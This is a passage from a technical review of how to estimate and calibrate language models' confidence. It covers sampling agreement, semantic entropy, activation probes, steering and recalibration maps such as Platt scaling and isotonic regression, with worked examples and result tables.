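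Estimating confidence from agreement assumes that many lines of reasoning lead to the one right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) traces this assumption to the original work on self-consistency, which used repeated answers to raise accuracy. For example, if a model were asked repeatedly which city hosted the 1952 Summer Olympics, its correct answers would all be Helsinki, while its wrong answers would be spread across several cities.

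1. Ask it 20 times, with the model's randomness setting (its temperature) high enough for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Suppose 14 name Helsinki, 4 name Stockholm and 2 name Oslo.
3. Return the answer of the largest group, Helsinki, and use its share as the confidence: 14/20 = 0.70.

The share is only an estimate of how often the model would give that answer. If the model would name Helsinki 70% of the time in the long run, the share in 20 samples has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.10, so 12 or 16 votes would be unremarkable. A 70% share also doesn't guarantee a 70% chance of being right. On a question with four options, the most common answer always gets at least 25% of the votes, even if the model's answers are no better than chance.

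Semantic entropy uses the whole split rather than just the largest group. If pₖ is the share of group k, it equals

−Σ pₖ ln pₖ = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy, measured here in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they scatter. If the six other answers were all Stockholm, the share giving the most common answer would still be 0.70, but the entropy would fall to 0.61. If they were six different cities, the entropy would rise to 1.15. This version, which *ShED-HD* (2025) calls the discrete variant, needs only counts. The fuller version in *OpenHalDet* (2026) also needs the likelihood of each sampled answer, which many commercial models don't provide.

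### Grouping answers by meaning

The usual rule, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) credits to Farquhar and colleagues, puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "Helsinki" and "the capital of Finland" belong together, but "Finland" goes in a separate group because hosting in Helsinki implies hosting in Finland but not the reverse. A second language model judges entailment. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), the program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. This reduces the number of comparisons, but one wrong judgement can split a group or merge two.

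An option that takes less computation is to turn each answer into a vector and group those that lie close together. For example, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a cosine similarity of 0.75 as the cut-off. But two sentences that differ only in a date or a name can have very similar vectors and still contradict each other. Wang and Zhang give this as a likely reason why entailment-based methods generally did better in their tests. Some of those methods average the agreement over all pairs of answers instead of sorting the answers into firm groups. With the 14–4–2 split, that average is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

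Even when answers are grouped perfectly, their level of agreement can mislead if the question has several right answers. A model asked to name any city that has hosted the Summer Olympics might give 12 different cities, all of them correct. Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem, because a model tends to settle on one reading and answer with apparent confidence. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) documents both problems and finds that existing methods work best on well-specified questions with one answer.

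### Rewording the question

Asking a question 20 times in exactly the same form can't reveal whether the answer depends on the wording or the order of the options. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) gave two models 48 four-option questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same across all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Some of the agreement under a fixed order therefore came from a preference for certain positions.

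One remedy is to reword the question several times and measure agreement across the versions. But rewording can change the meaning, and *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that comparing answers is an unreliable way to tell whether a question is ambiguous. Equivalent versions can produce spurious disagreement, and versions with different meanings can happen to get the same answer.

### Agreement and stated confidence compared

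Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives averages over three sets of free-answer questions, with 500 questions from each. In the "stated distribution" method, the model lists several candidate answers and "none of the above", with probabilities that sum to one.

| | Sampled answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
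| Stated distribution | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Average pairwise agreement | 5 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Agreement across reworded questions | 5 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Stated confidence, pooled by answer | 5 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Stated distribution, pooled by answer | 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Agreement does beat a plain request for a confidence level, but a better-worded request does about as well with a fifth of the samples. The best results come from using both. (The ECEs are rougher than the AUROCs, because semantic entropy and several other scores are not probabilities and had to go through a conversion first.)

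Pooling can also worsen calibration when a model is nearly always right. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, GPT-5-mini got about 95% right, and its single stated confidence had an ECE of 0.01. Pooling over five samples raised the ECE to 0.11. Wang and Zhang attribute this to a few stray answers pulling the confidence down too far.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much each extra sample improves uncertainty estimates. They ran three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, mostly multiple choice. Their hybrid estimate is the simple average of the vote share and the mean confidence stated with the winning answer. If two samples agree and state 80% and 90% confidence, the hybrid estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925.

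| AUROC | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Hybrid, 2 | Hybrid, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

With two samples, the hybrid beat either signal alone with eight in every field. Agreement is weak at two samples partly because the share of matching answers can only be 50% or 100%, and the stated confidence breaks the resulting ties. The exact weights hardly matter, as long as neither is zero. Stated confidence is not always the stronger signal. On law questions with eight samples, it reached only 0.594, compared with 0.668 for agreement. Del and colleagues measured only discrimination, so their results don't show that the hybrid's numbers are calibrated.

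More elaborate hybrids also did well in Wang and Zhang's tests. DiNCo, the method of *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), adjusts a model's stated confidence using its confidence in rival answers. Suppose a model gives Helsinki 90% but, asked separately, gives Stockholm 60%. Only one answer can be correct, but the probabilities add up to 150%, so DiNCo scales Helsinki down to 0.9/1.5 = 0.60. It then averages this with the vote share of 0.70 to get 0.65. DiNCo had an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.13.

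SteerConf asks the question under prompts that push the model towards caution or confidence, then multiplies the average stated confidence by two measures of how stable the responses are. Neither measure can exceed one, so the multiplication can lower the confidence but never raise it. SteerConf had the highest AUROC, 0.83, but it can be underconfident. With GPT-5-mini on CoQA, its answers were right 96% of the time, yet its ECE was 0.44.

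Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute for reasoning models because each answer requires a long chain of reasoning. Ding found that stopping as soon as the answers reached a consensus cut the average from 50 samples to about 20 without raising the error rate. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) moves most of the computation to a preparation stage. It checks whether two answers agree on each of many questions, then pools the results to learn how a score that takes little compute relates to the rate of agreement. After that, a new question needs only one answer. But the score predicts agreement rather than correctness, and the two can differ widely.

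### When a model repeats the same mistake

If a model names Stockholm in all 20 answers and Stockholm is wrong, self-consistency gives that answer 100% confidence. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*, and count one when all 15 samples match the model's main answer and that answer is wrong. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied from sample to sample. When the wrong answers were all self-consistent errors, its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance or worse.

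That collapse follows almost by definition, since a method that relies on disagreement can't detect errors selected for having none. More worryingly, across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes.

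In Ding's main experiment, 53 people on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 in all. On the hard questions in GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Used as a probability, the majority answer's vote share had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, its answers were correct slightly more often, and its ECE was 0.30.

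Some of GPQA's questions appear to be ambiguous or mislabelled, which inflates these error rates. Still, the same pattern held in a smaller check on newer models. When at least 80% of its ten samples agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Having the model reason before it answers helps somewhat. For GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. A bigger change is to ask other models, which may not share the mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, define a model's total uncertainty as

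1 − the average similarity between its answers and those of a panel of models

Suppose a model always answers Stockholm, and the panel consists of that model, one other that also answers Stockholm, and three that answer Helsinki. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, the model's average similarity to the panel is 2/5, so its uncertainty is 0.6. The uncertainty would be zero if it were measured only from the model's agreement with itself.

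Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten samples from one small model with ten from a panel of five, two from each. Averaged over the five models, the panel did better on all ten tasks. AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, the multi-step questions that also appear in the training experiments, and by 0.13 on translation. The gains were small on tasks where right answers can take many forms, because good models then disagree even when they are right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

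*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) estimates whether a model's answer is correct by measuring how improbable its words are under a second model, which doesn't have to answer the question itself. On the MMLU exam, this measure predicted correctness better than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs of models. It needs no repeated sampling, but it does require access to the second model's token probabilities.

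This depends on different models making different mistakes, and the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer. Ding found much more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 GPQA questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance.

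The two figures measure different things, because Ding's excludes every question that one of the models got right. Each GPQA question also has only three wrong options, while a free-answer question can have any number of wrong answers. A second model is therefore probably a better check on open factual questions than on hard multiple-choice ones, but agreement between models from two companies is still not independent confirmation.

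### Why a vote share is not the chance of an event

A model that repeats the same answer to a trivia question is more likely to be right, but a model can also repeat the same forecast about an uncertain event. Suppose a model is asked 20 times whether State A and State B will sign a ceasefire by 30 June, and answers "yes, 70%" every time. The vote share for "yes" is 100% and the semantic entropy is zero, but the model's stated probability of a ceasefire is still 70%. A hybrid method that averages the vote share and the stated probability would report 85%, which is worse than 70% if the 70% was well calibrated.

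A divided vote can also mislead. If 14 answers are "yes, 55%" and 6 are "no, 55%", the vote share for "yes" is 70%, but the average stated probability of a ceasefire is 52%. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (2024) describes agreement-based confidence scores as measures of how stable a model's responses are, and those responses can consistently rate an event as uncertain.

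## Reading confidence from a model's internal activations

Repeated sampling infers a model's confidence from the text it writes. If the developer has released the model's weights, researchers can also examine the computation that produces the text. Many of them think this computation contains a better estimate of whether an answer is right than the one the model states, and that overconfidence is therefore mainly a failure to report that estimate accurately. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) made an early case for this view by showing that a simple classifier, using the model's internal activations at the words of its answer, detected errors better than existing methods.

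### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer will prove right. The model itself stays frozen, meaning that training changes only the probe. The simplest probe multiplies each activation in the list h by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability:

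z = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe converts a total of 0 to 50% and a total of 0.85 to 70%. It is trained on answers marked right or wrong. If p is the probability it gives that an answer is right, the penalty is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. An output of 70% is therefore penalized 0.36 if the answer is right and 1.20 if it is wrong. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so right-or-wrong marks are enough to train calibrated probabilities, as with ConfTuner.

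Probes usually work best on a model's middle layers. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), probes on five open models were generally best calibrated around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers. The probes beat the models' stated confidence on factual, logical and mathematical questions, with ECE 0.17 lower and AUROC 0.10 higher on the factual ones.

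In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Xi, Zhang and colleagues placed their probe at the last token before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning. They trained it on 10,000 trivia questions. On new trivia questions, the probe for Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. Across two models and four sets of factual questions, the probes' ECE was 5 to 38 times lower.

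### Probes on forecasting questions

The main test on world events comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a study by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which develops forecasting models. The model tested was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a Qwen model that Eternis had trained with reinforcement learning to forecast. The questions came from OpenForesight, a set of free-answer questions about the news, such as which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. Most prompts include five news articles, and a language model marks the answers against what happened.

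A forecast can involve thousands of tokens of evidence and reasoning, so the probe has to combine activations from many positions. The researchers tried three ways of doing this at each of the model's 36 layers:

- Mean pooling averages the activations over all tokens.
- Attention pooling learns which tokens to give more weight.
- Covariance pooling measures which patterns of activation tend to occur together across the text.

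Attention probes discriminated well but were overconfident. Covariance probes discriminated about as well and were much better calibrated, so the researchers chose one that uses layer 21 activations from the text near the end of the reasoning. They tested this probe on ten answers to each of 302 questions. They also trained probes on two general-purpose GLM models with no special training in forecasting.

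| | Stated confidence: AUROC | ECE | Probe: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.102 |

The Eternis model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated when it was below 50%, but much too high when it was above 50%. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time. The probe's estimates stayed close to the observed frequencies across the whole range.

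This result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it first appears. The probe distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the model's stated probabilities did, so its only advantage was calibration. A function fitted to earlier stated probabilities might achieve the same without using the activations, but the researchers did not test this on forecasts. They did test it on competition mathematics, with a Qwen model trained by DCPO. The corrected stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe discriminated better. The researchers also seem to have chosen the layer and pooling method based on results from the same 302 questions, which may slightly inflate the probe's measured performance.

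The GLM results are stronger because the probes also improved discrimination, which no order-preserving correction could do. However, the models often drafted an answer or a probability in their reasoning, where the probe could read it. After the researchers removed such cases, the AUROC gain was still 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149, but it was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that included zero.

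### What written reasoning changes

Probes that read the Eternis 8B model at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. To find out how much of a forecast is fixed by then, Sarfati and colleagues gave the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty reasoning block, so it had to answer at once. Its stated confidence was nearly the same as when it reasoned first. Average confidence per question had a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions on the main test set, and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of questions from Al Jazeera.

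The immediate answer matched the model's usual answer on 67% of the main test questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Reasoning helped most when the immediate answer was moderately uncertain. A classifier that used this pattern to decide when to skip reasoning cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% without a measurable loss of accuracy.

The written reasoning also does not always show what changed a forecast. When the researchers removed one news article at a time from the 8B model's prompts, the stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases, so a probe could help an analyst notice that a source mattered even though the model never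 mentioned it.

### Steering the stated number

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why a model doesn't state a good confidence estimate if its activations contain one. They studied open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In a Qwen model, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and the second up to 85%.

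Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For these probes, it was below 0.04 at every layer. That alone proves little, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A better test deleted the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, so the model's stated number came largely from other directions.

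A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to commit to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was more closely tied to whether a model would answer or abstain than to whether it would be right.

Miao and Ungar also found that a model's internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence conflicted when it was asked to solve a problem and rate its confidence in one response. They compared the direction from low to high accuracy in the model's activations with the direction from low to high stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two reached +0.26 when the model was asked only to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it was asked to do both. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the rating first and they took the measurements before the model had written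 anything, so the cause would have to be the request to do both tasks.

Their remedy is to change the activations while the model states its confidence. They asked the same questions with 11 different instructions, from very cautious to neutral, and subtracted the average activations behind low stated confidence (below 25%) from those behind high stated confidence (above 75%). The difference is a steering vector v. Adding a multiple of it to one layer's activations,

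h′ = h + αv

raises stated confidence if α is positive and lowers it if α is negative. On mathematics questions, Llama stated 45% on average without steering, 37% with α = −0.25 and 86% with α = 0.75.

The full method first uses a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving the problem, then uses a fitted curve to find the steering strength α that should make the model state that estimate. For example, if the probe estimates 37%, Llama needs an α of about −0.25. The model states its confidence 50 times under this steering, and the average is the final figure. The model works on the problem in a separate run, so the steering can't affect its answer.

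| ECE on mathematics questions | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Steered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

SteerConf, which changes only the prompt, did worse on all three models and made Llama's calibration much worse. But the comparison omits the obvious alternative of reporting the probe's estimate directly, without steering. The steered number is a copy of that estimate and takes 50 extra samples to obtain, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about what controls stated confidence than as a practical way to calibrate it. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes a later method that uses a probe to decide how strongly to intervene on each response, so that it lowers confidence mainly where the answer is probably wrong.

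### Whether the knowledge is really hidden

Several recent experiments suggest that most of the information in activations is also available in the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small Qwen model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the threshold for "yes" increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score gap.

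*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple probe, built from 50 labelled questions, with the probabilities that 12 models gave to the option letters in three knowledge exams. The output probabilities did better in all 36 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe did better for 11 of the 12 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to output-based signals raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions modestly, by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. Output probabilities also differ from the probabilities a model states in words, so a model with informative output probabilities can still report its confidence badly.

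Much of what a probe detects may also be the difficulty of the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) found that probes could predict whether a model would be right about as well from another model's activations as from its own. The model's own activations gave a clear advantage, about 5%, only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and they gave no advantage in mathematics. This fits Moran's finding that different models' judgments of which questions are hard overlap.

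A probe that mostly recognizes hard questions may be enough for a user who only wants a calibrated number, but it is less useful for choosing between answers to the same question. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, their probe's AUROC was only about 0.65, and picking the answer it rated highest was hardly better than a majority vote. For the question "Who will lead State A's government on 1 January?", such a probe might show that the model's answers are unreliable but help little in choosing among the names.

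### Access, labels and unfamiliar questions

A probe needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. Kale could therefore test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on their stated confidence. Developers could train a model to state its probe's estimate, so that users wouldn't need the activations. Xi and colleagues did this by replacing the confidence figures in a model's own responses with the probe's estimates, then fine-tuning the model on the edited responses. In one response, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The probe's estimate was 66%, so the training example became "York, 66". After this training, expected calibration error on factual questions from unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

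Probes also need labelled outcomes. These already exist for trivia, but a forecasting probe needs questions whose outcomes are now known. Each GLM probe used 11,835 answers to 3,945 such questions.

The most serious limit of probes is that they may not work on questions unlike those they were trained on. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) and scored how well each picked out unreliable answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On short answers from a Llama model, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. It scored 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets and 0.26 after training on just one other dataset of the same type. The probability the model gave to its whole answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 throughout. A likely explanation is that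 probes trained on different tasks rely on largely different directions in the model's activations, as *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found.

A probe's calibration sometimes transfers to new kinds of questions. The trivia probe for Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.014 on a different set of factual questions. On mathematics, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

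The Eternis probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence on two news sources outside its training set, but worse calibrated than it had been on the original test questions. Its ECE rose from 0.044 on the original questions to 0.064 on Sky Sports questions, while the ECE of stated confidence stayed about the same, at 0.089. On Al Jazeera questions, the ECE was 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence, so the probe was worse calibrated there than stated confidence had been on the original questions. The Sky Sports prompts and one of the two sets of Al Jazeera prompts contained no news articles, so unfamiliar subjects may not be the only reason for the decline.

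## Correcting stated probabilities after the fact

If a model's 90% answers are right only 70% of the time, an easy fix is to report 70% in place of 90%. Recalibration does this for the whole range of stated probabilities. An analyst collects some of the model's past answers or forecasts with known outcomes (the calibration set), fits a function from stated probability to observed frequency (the calibration map), and applies it to each new stated probability.

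Recalibration takes very little computation. It needs no retraining, repeated sampling or access to activations, so it works on closed models that return only text. It also doesn't change the model's reasoning. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the usual recalibration maps correct the confidence without changing the model's predictions. Some of the training methods above made models less accurate.

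A map is also easy to audit, because anyone disputing a decision based on it can check the stated number, the corrected number and the cut-off. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, used recalibrated confidence to decide which answers to pass to a person. For Qwen2.5 14B on one test, those were the answers whose corrected confidence fell below 70.2%. The map lowered a stated 100% to 94%, so that answer was not passed on. It lowered a stated 90% on a legal question about domestic violence to 69.6%, so that question went to a person, and the model's answer was wrong.

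One drawback is that the model's text may still contain "70%" after the map changes the figure to 81%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) deals with this by correcting the confidence first and then rewriting the answer with hedging phrases that match it.

### The five standard maps

Three of the maps work with log-odds. If the stated probability is c, its log-odds are

z = ln(c / (1 − c))

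which is 0 for 50%, 0.85 for 70% and 2.20 for 90%. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which also appears in probes, converts log-odds back into a probability.

| Map | Corrected probability | What the data must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T) | T |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | a and b |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln c − b ln(1 − c) + d) | a, b and d |
| Histogram binning | share of past answers in the same bin that were right | one share per bin |
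| Isotonic regression | best-fitting step function that never decreases | the steps and their heights |

Temperature scaling pulls probabilities towards 50% if T is above 1 and sharpens them if T is below 1. With T = 2, 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. Platt scaling adds a shift, which helps if a model's probabilities are all too high. With slope a = 1 and shift b = −1, 90% becomes 77% and 50% becomes 27%.

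Beta calibration can correct high probabilities differently from low ones, so it would suit a forecaster like the Eternis 8B model, which was overconfident mainly above 50%. Beta calibration with a = b is Platt scaling, and Platt scaling with b = 0 is temperature scaling, as Viti and Holler (2026) explain in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, a paper on image analysis. Analysts usually fit all three by minimizing the same logarithmic penalty used to train probes.

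Histogram binning and isotonic regression correct stated probabilities without assuming a formula. If a model has given 100 answers at four levels of confidence, for example, histogram binning can treat each level as its own bin.

| Stated | Answers | Right | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 53% |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 53% |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 70% |
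| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 80% |

Histogram binning gives the answers stated at 80% a lower corrected probability than the answers stated at 70%. Isotonic regression requires that the corrected probability never fall as the stated probability rises, so it pools the two groups, in which 16 of 30 answers were right, and gives both 53%. The result has the lowest Brier score on the calibration set of any map that meets this requirement.

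### The ceasefire forecast, corrected

Suppose a model's past forecasts were too cautious, and Platt scaling fitted to them has a slope of a = 1.73 and no shift. For the 70% ceasefire forecast,

z = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847

1.73 × 0.847 = 1.466

σ(1.466) = 0.812

The map therefore raises 70% to about 81%. It also raises 90% to 98%, lowers 10% to 2%, and leaves 50% where it is.

Whether correcting a stated probability of 70% helps depends on how often events that the model puts at 70% happen. If they happen with probability p, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

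| How often such events happen | Expected score for 70% | Expected score for 81.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.250 | 0.285 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.223 |
| 85% | 0.150 | 0.129 |

The forecast closer to p, the true frequency of the events, has the better expected Brier score. The midpoint between 70% and 81.2% is 75.6%, so correcting 70% to 81.2% helps only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time. In the ten invented forecasts, only two of the five 70% events happened, and this correction map would worsen the overall Brier score from 0.17 to about 0.205.

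### What an increasing map cannot improve

A strictly increasing map keeps the probabilities in the same order, so it can't change AUROC. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing. Platt scaling is strictly increasing if its slope is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and test that Shen studied.

Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it creates ties. In the 100-answer example, comparing the 80% answers with the 70% answers gives 40 pairs in the right order and 60 in the wrong order. Merging the two levels turns all 100 pairs into ties, which together count as 50 correct pairs instead of 40. But merging removes distinctions that might have been useful. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 confidence levels to about five, and in the worst cases to one.

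### Small calibration sets

Flexible correction maps can fit the noise in a small sample. If 200 past answers fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has only 20. In a bin where the long-run success rate is 70%, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.10, so the correction could easily be off by ten percentage points. Platt scaling is less prone to this problem because it uses all 200 answers to fit just two parameters.

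Isotonic regression is least reliable at the extremes. If the three answers with the highest confidence all happened to be right, it would map their confidence to 100%. For this reason, practitioners commonly keep its output slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey.

Overfitting seems to be less of a problem in practice than these warnings suggest. Shen fitted each map on 200 questions, and isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in 12 of the 22 cases and a higher one in seven. One likely reason is that models state so few different numbers that a flexible map has little to overfit. ECE also doesn't penalize a map for merging confidence levels.

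### Before and after on known-answer questions

Shen tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The last row averages all 22 pairs of model and question set.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE before | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, science | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
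| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 75.8% | 0.538 | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Gemma 3 12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.640 | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Average | 55.9% | 0.538 | 0.343 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.051 |

Recalibration removed most of the error on average, but it made Qwen2.5 14B slightly worse on science questions. That model was already well calibrated there, so the fitted correction mostly added noise.

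Temperature scaling did worst because it can't move a probability across 50%. Gemma 3 1B stated high confidence but was right only about a quarter of the time, so even an extreme temperature left a gap of at least 24 points. Platt scaling closed that gap because it adds a shift that can move probabilities below 50%. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective, while Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression gave similar results.

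Recalibrated confidence can have a low ECE and still barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 1B's AUROC was barely above chance, so its corrected confidence can be little more than its average accuracy repeated for every answer. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar example from larger models, with 1,953 answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 on 20 difficult benchmarks. The constant forecast in the table is not from the paper. It uses the overall accuracy, about 52%, as the confidence for every answer.

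| | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Constant 52% | 0.5 | 0.249 | 0 |
| Pinocchio, a trained predictor | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Isotonic regression almost eliminated the calibration error, but the corrected confidence was only slightly more useful than the constant.

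Each map also has to match the model and the type of question. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shen found that the best temperature was 0.97 on science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. In the 14 cases where temperature scaling could work, a single shared temperature gave an average ECE of 0.157. Fitting a separate temperature for each test only reduced this to 0.155, but fitting one for each combination of model and test reduced it to 0.072.

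### Problems peculiar to stated numbers

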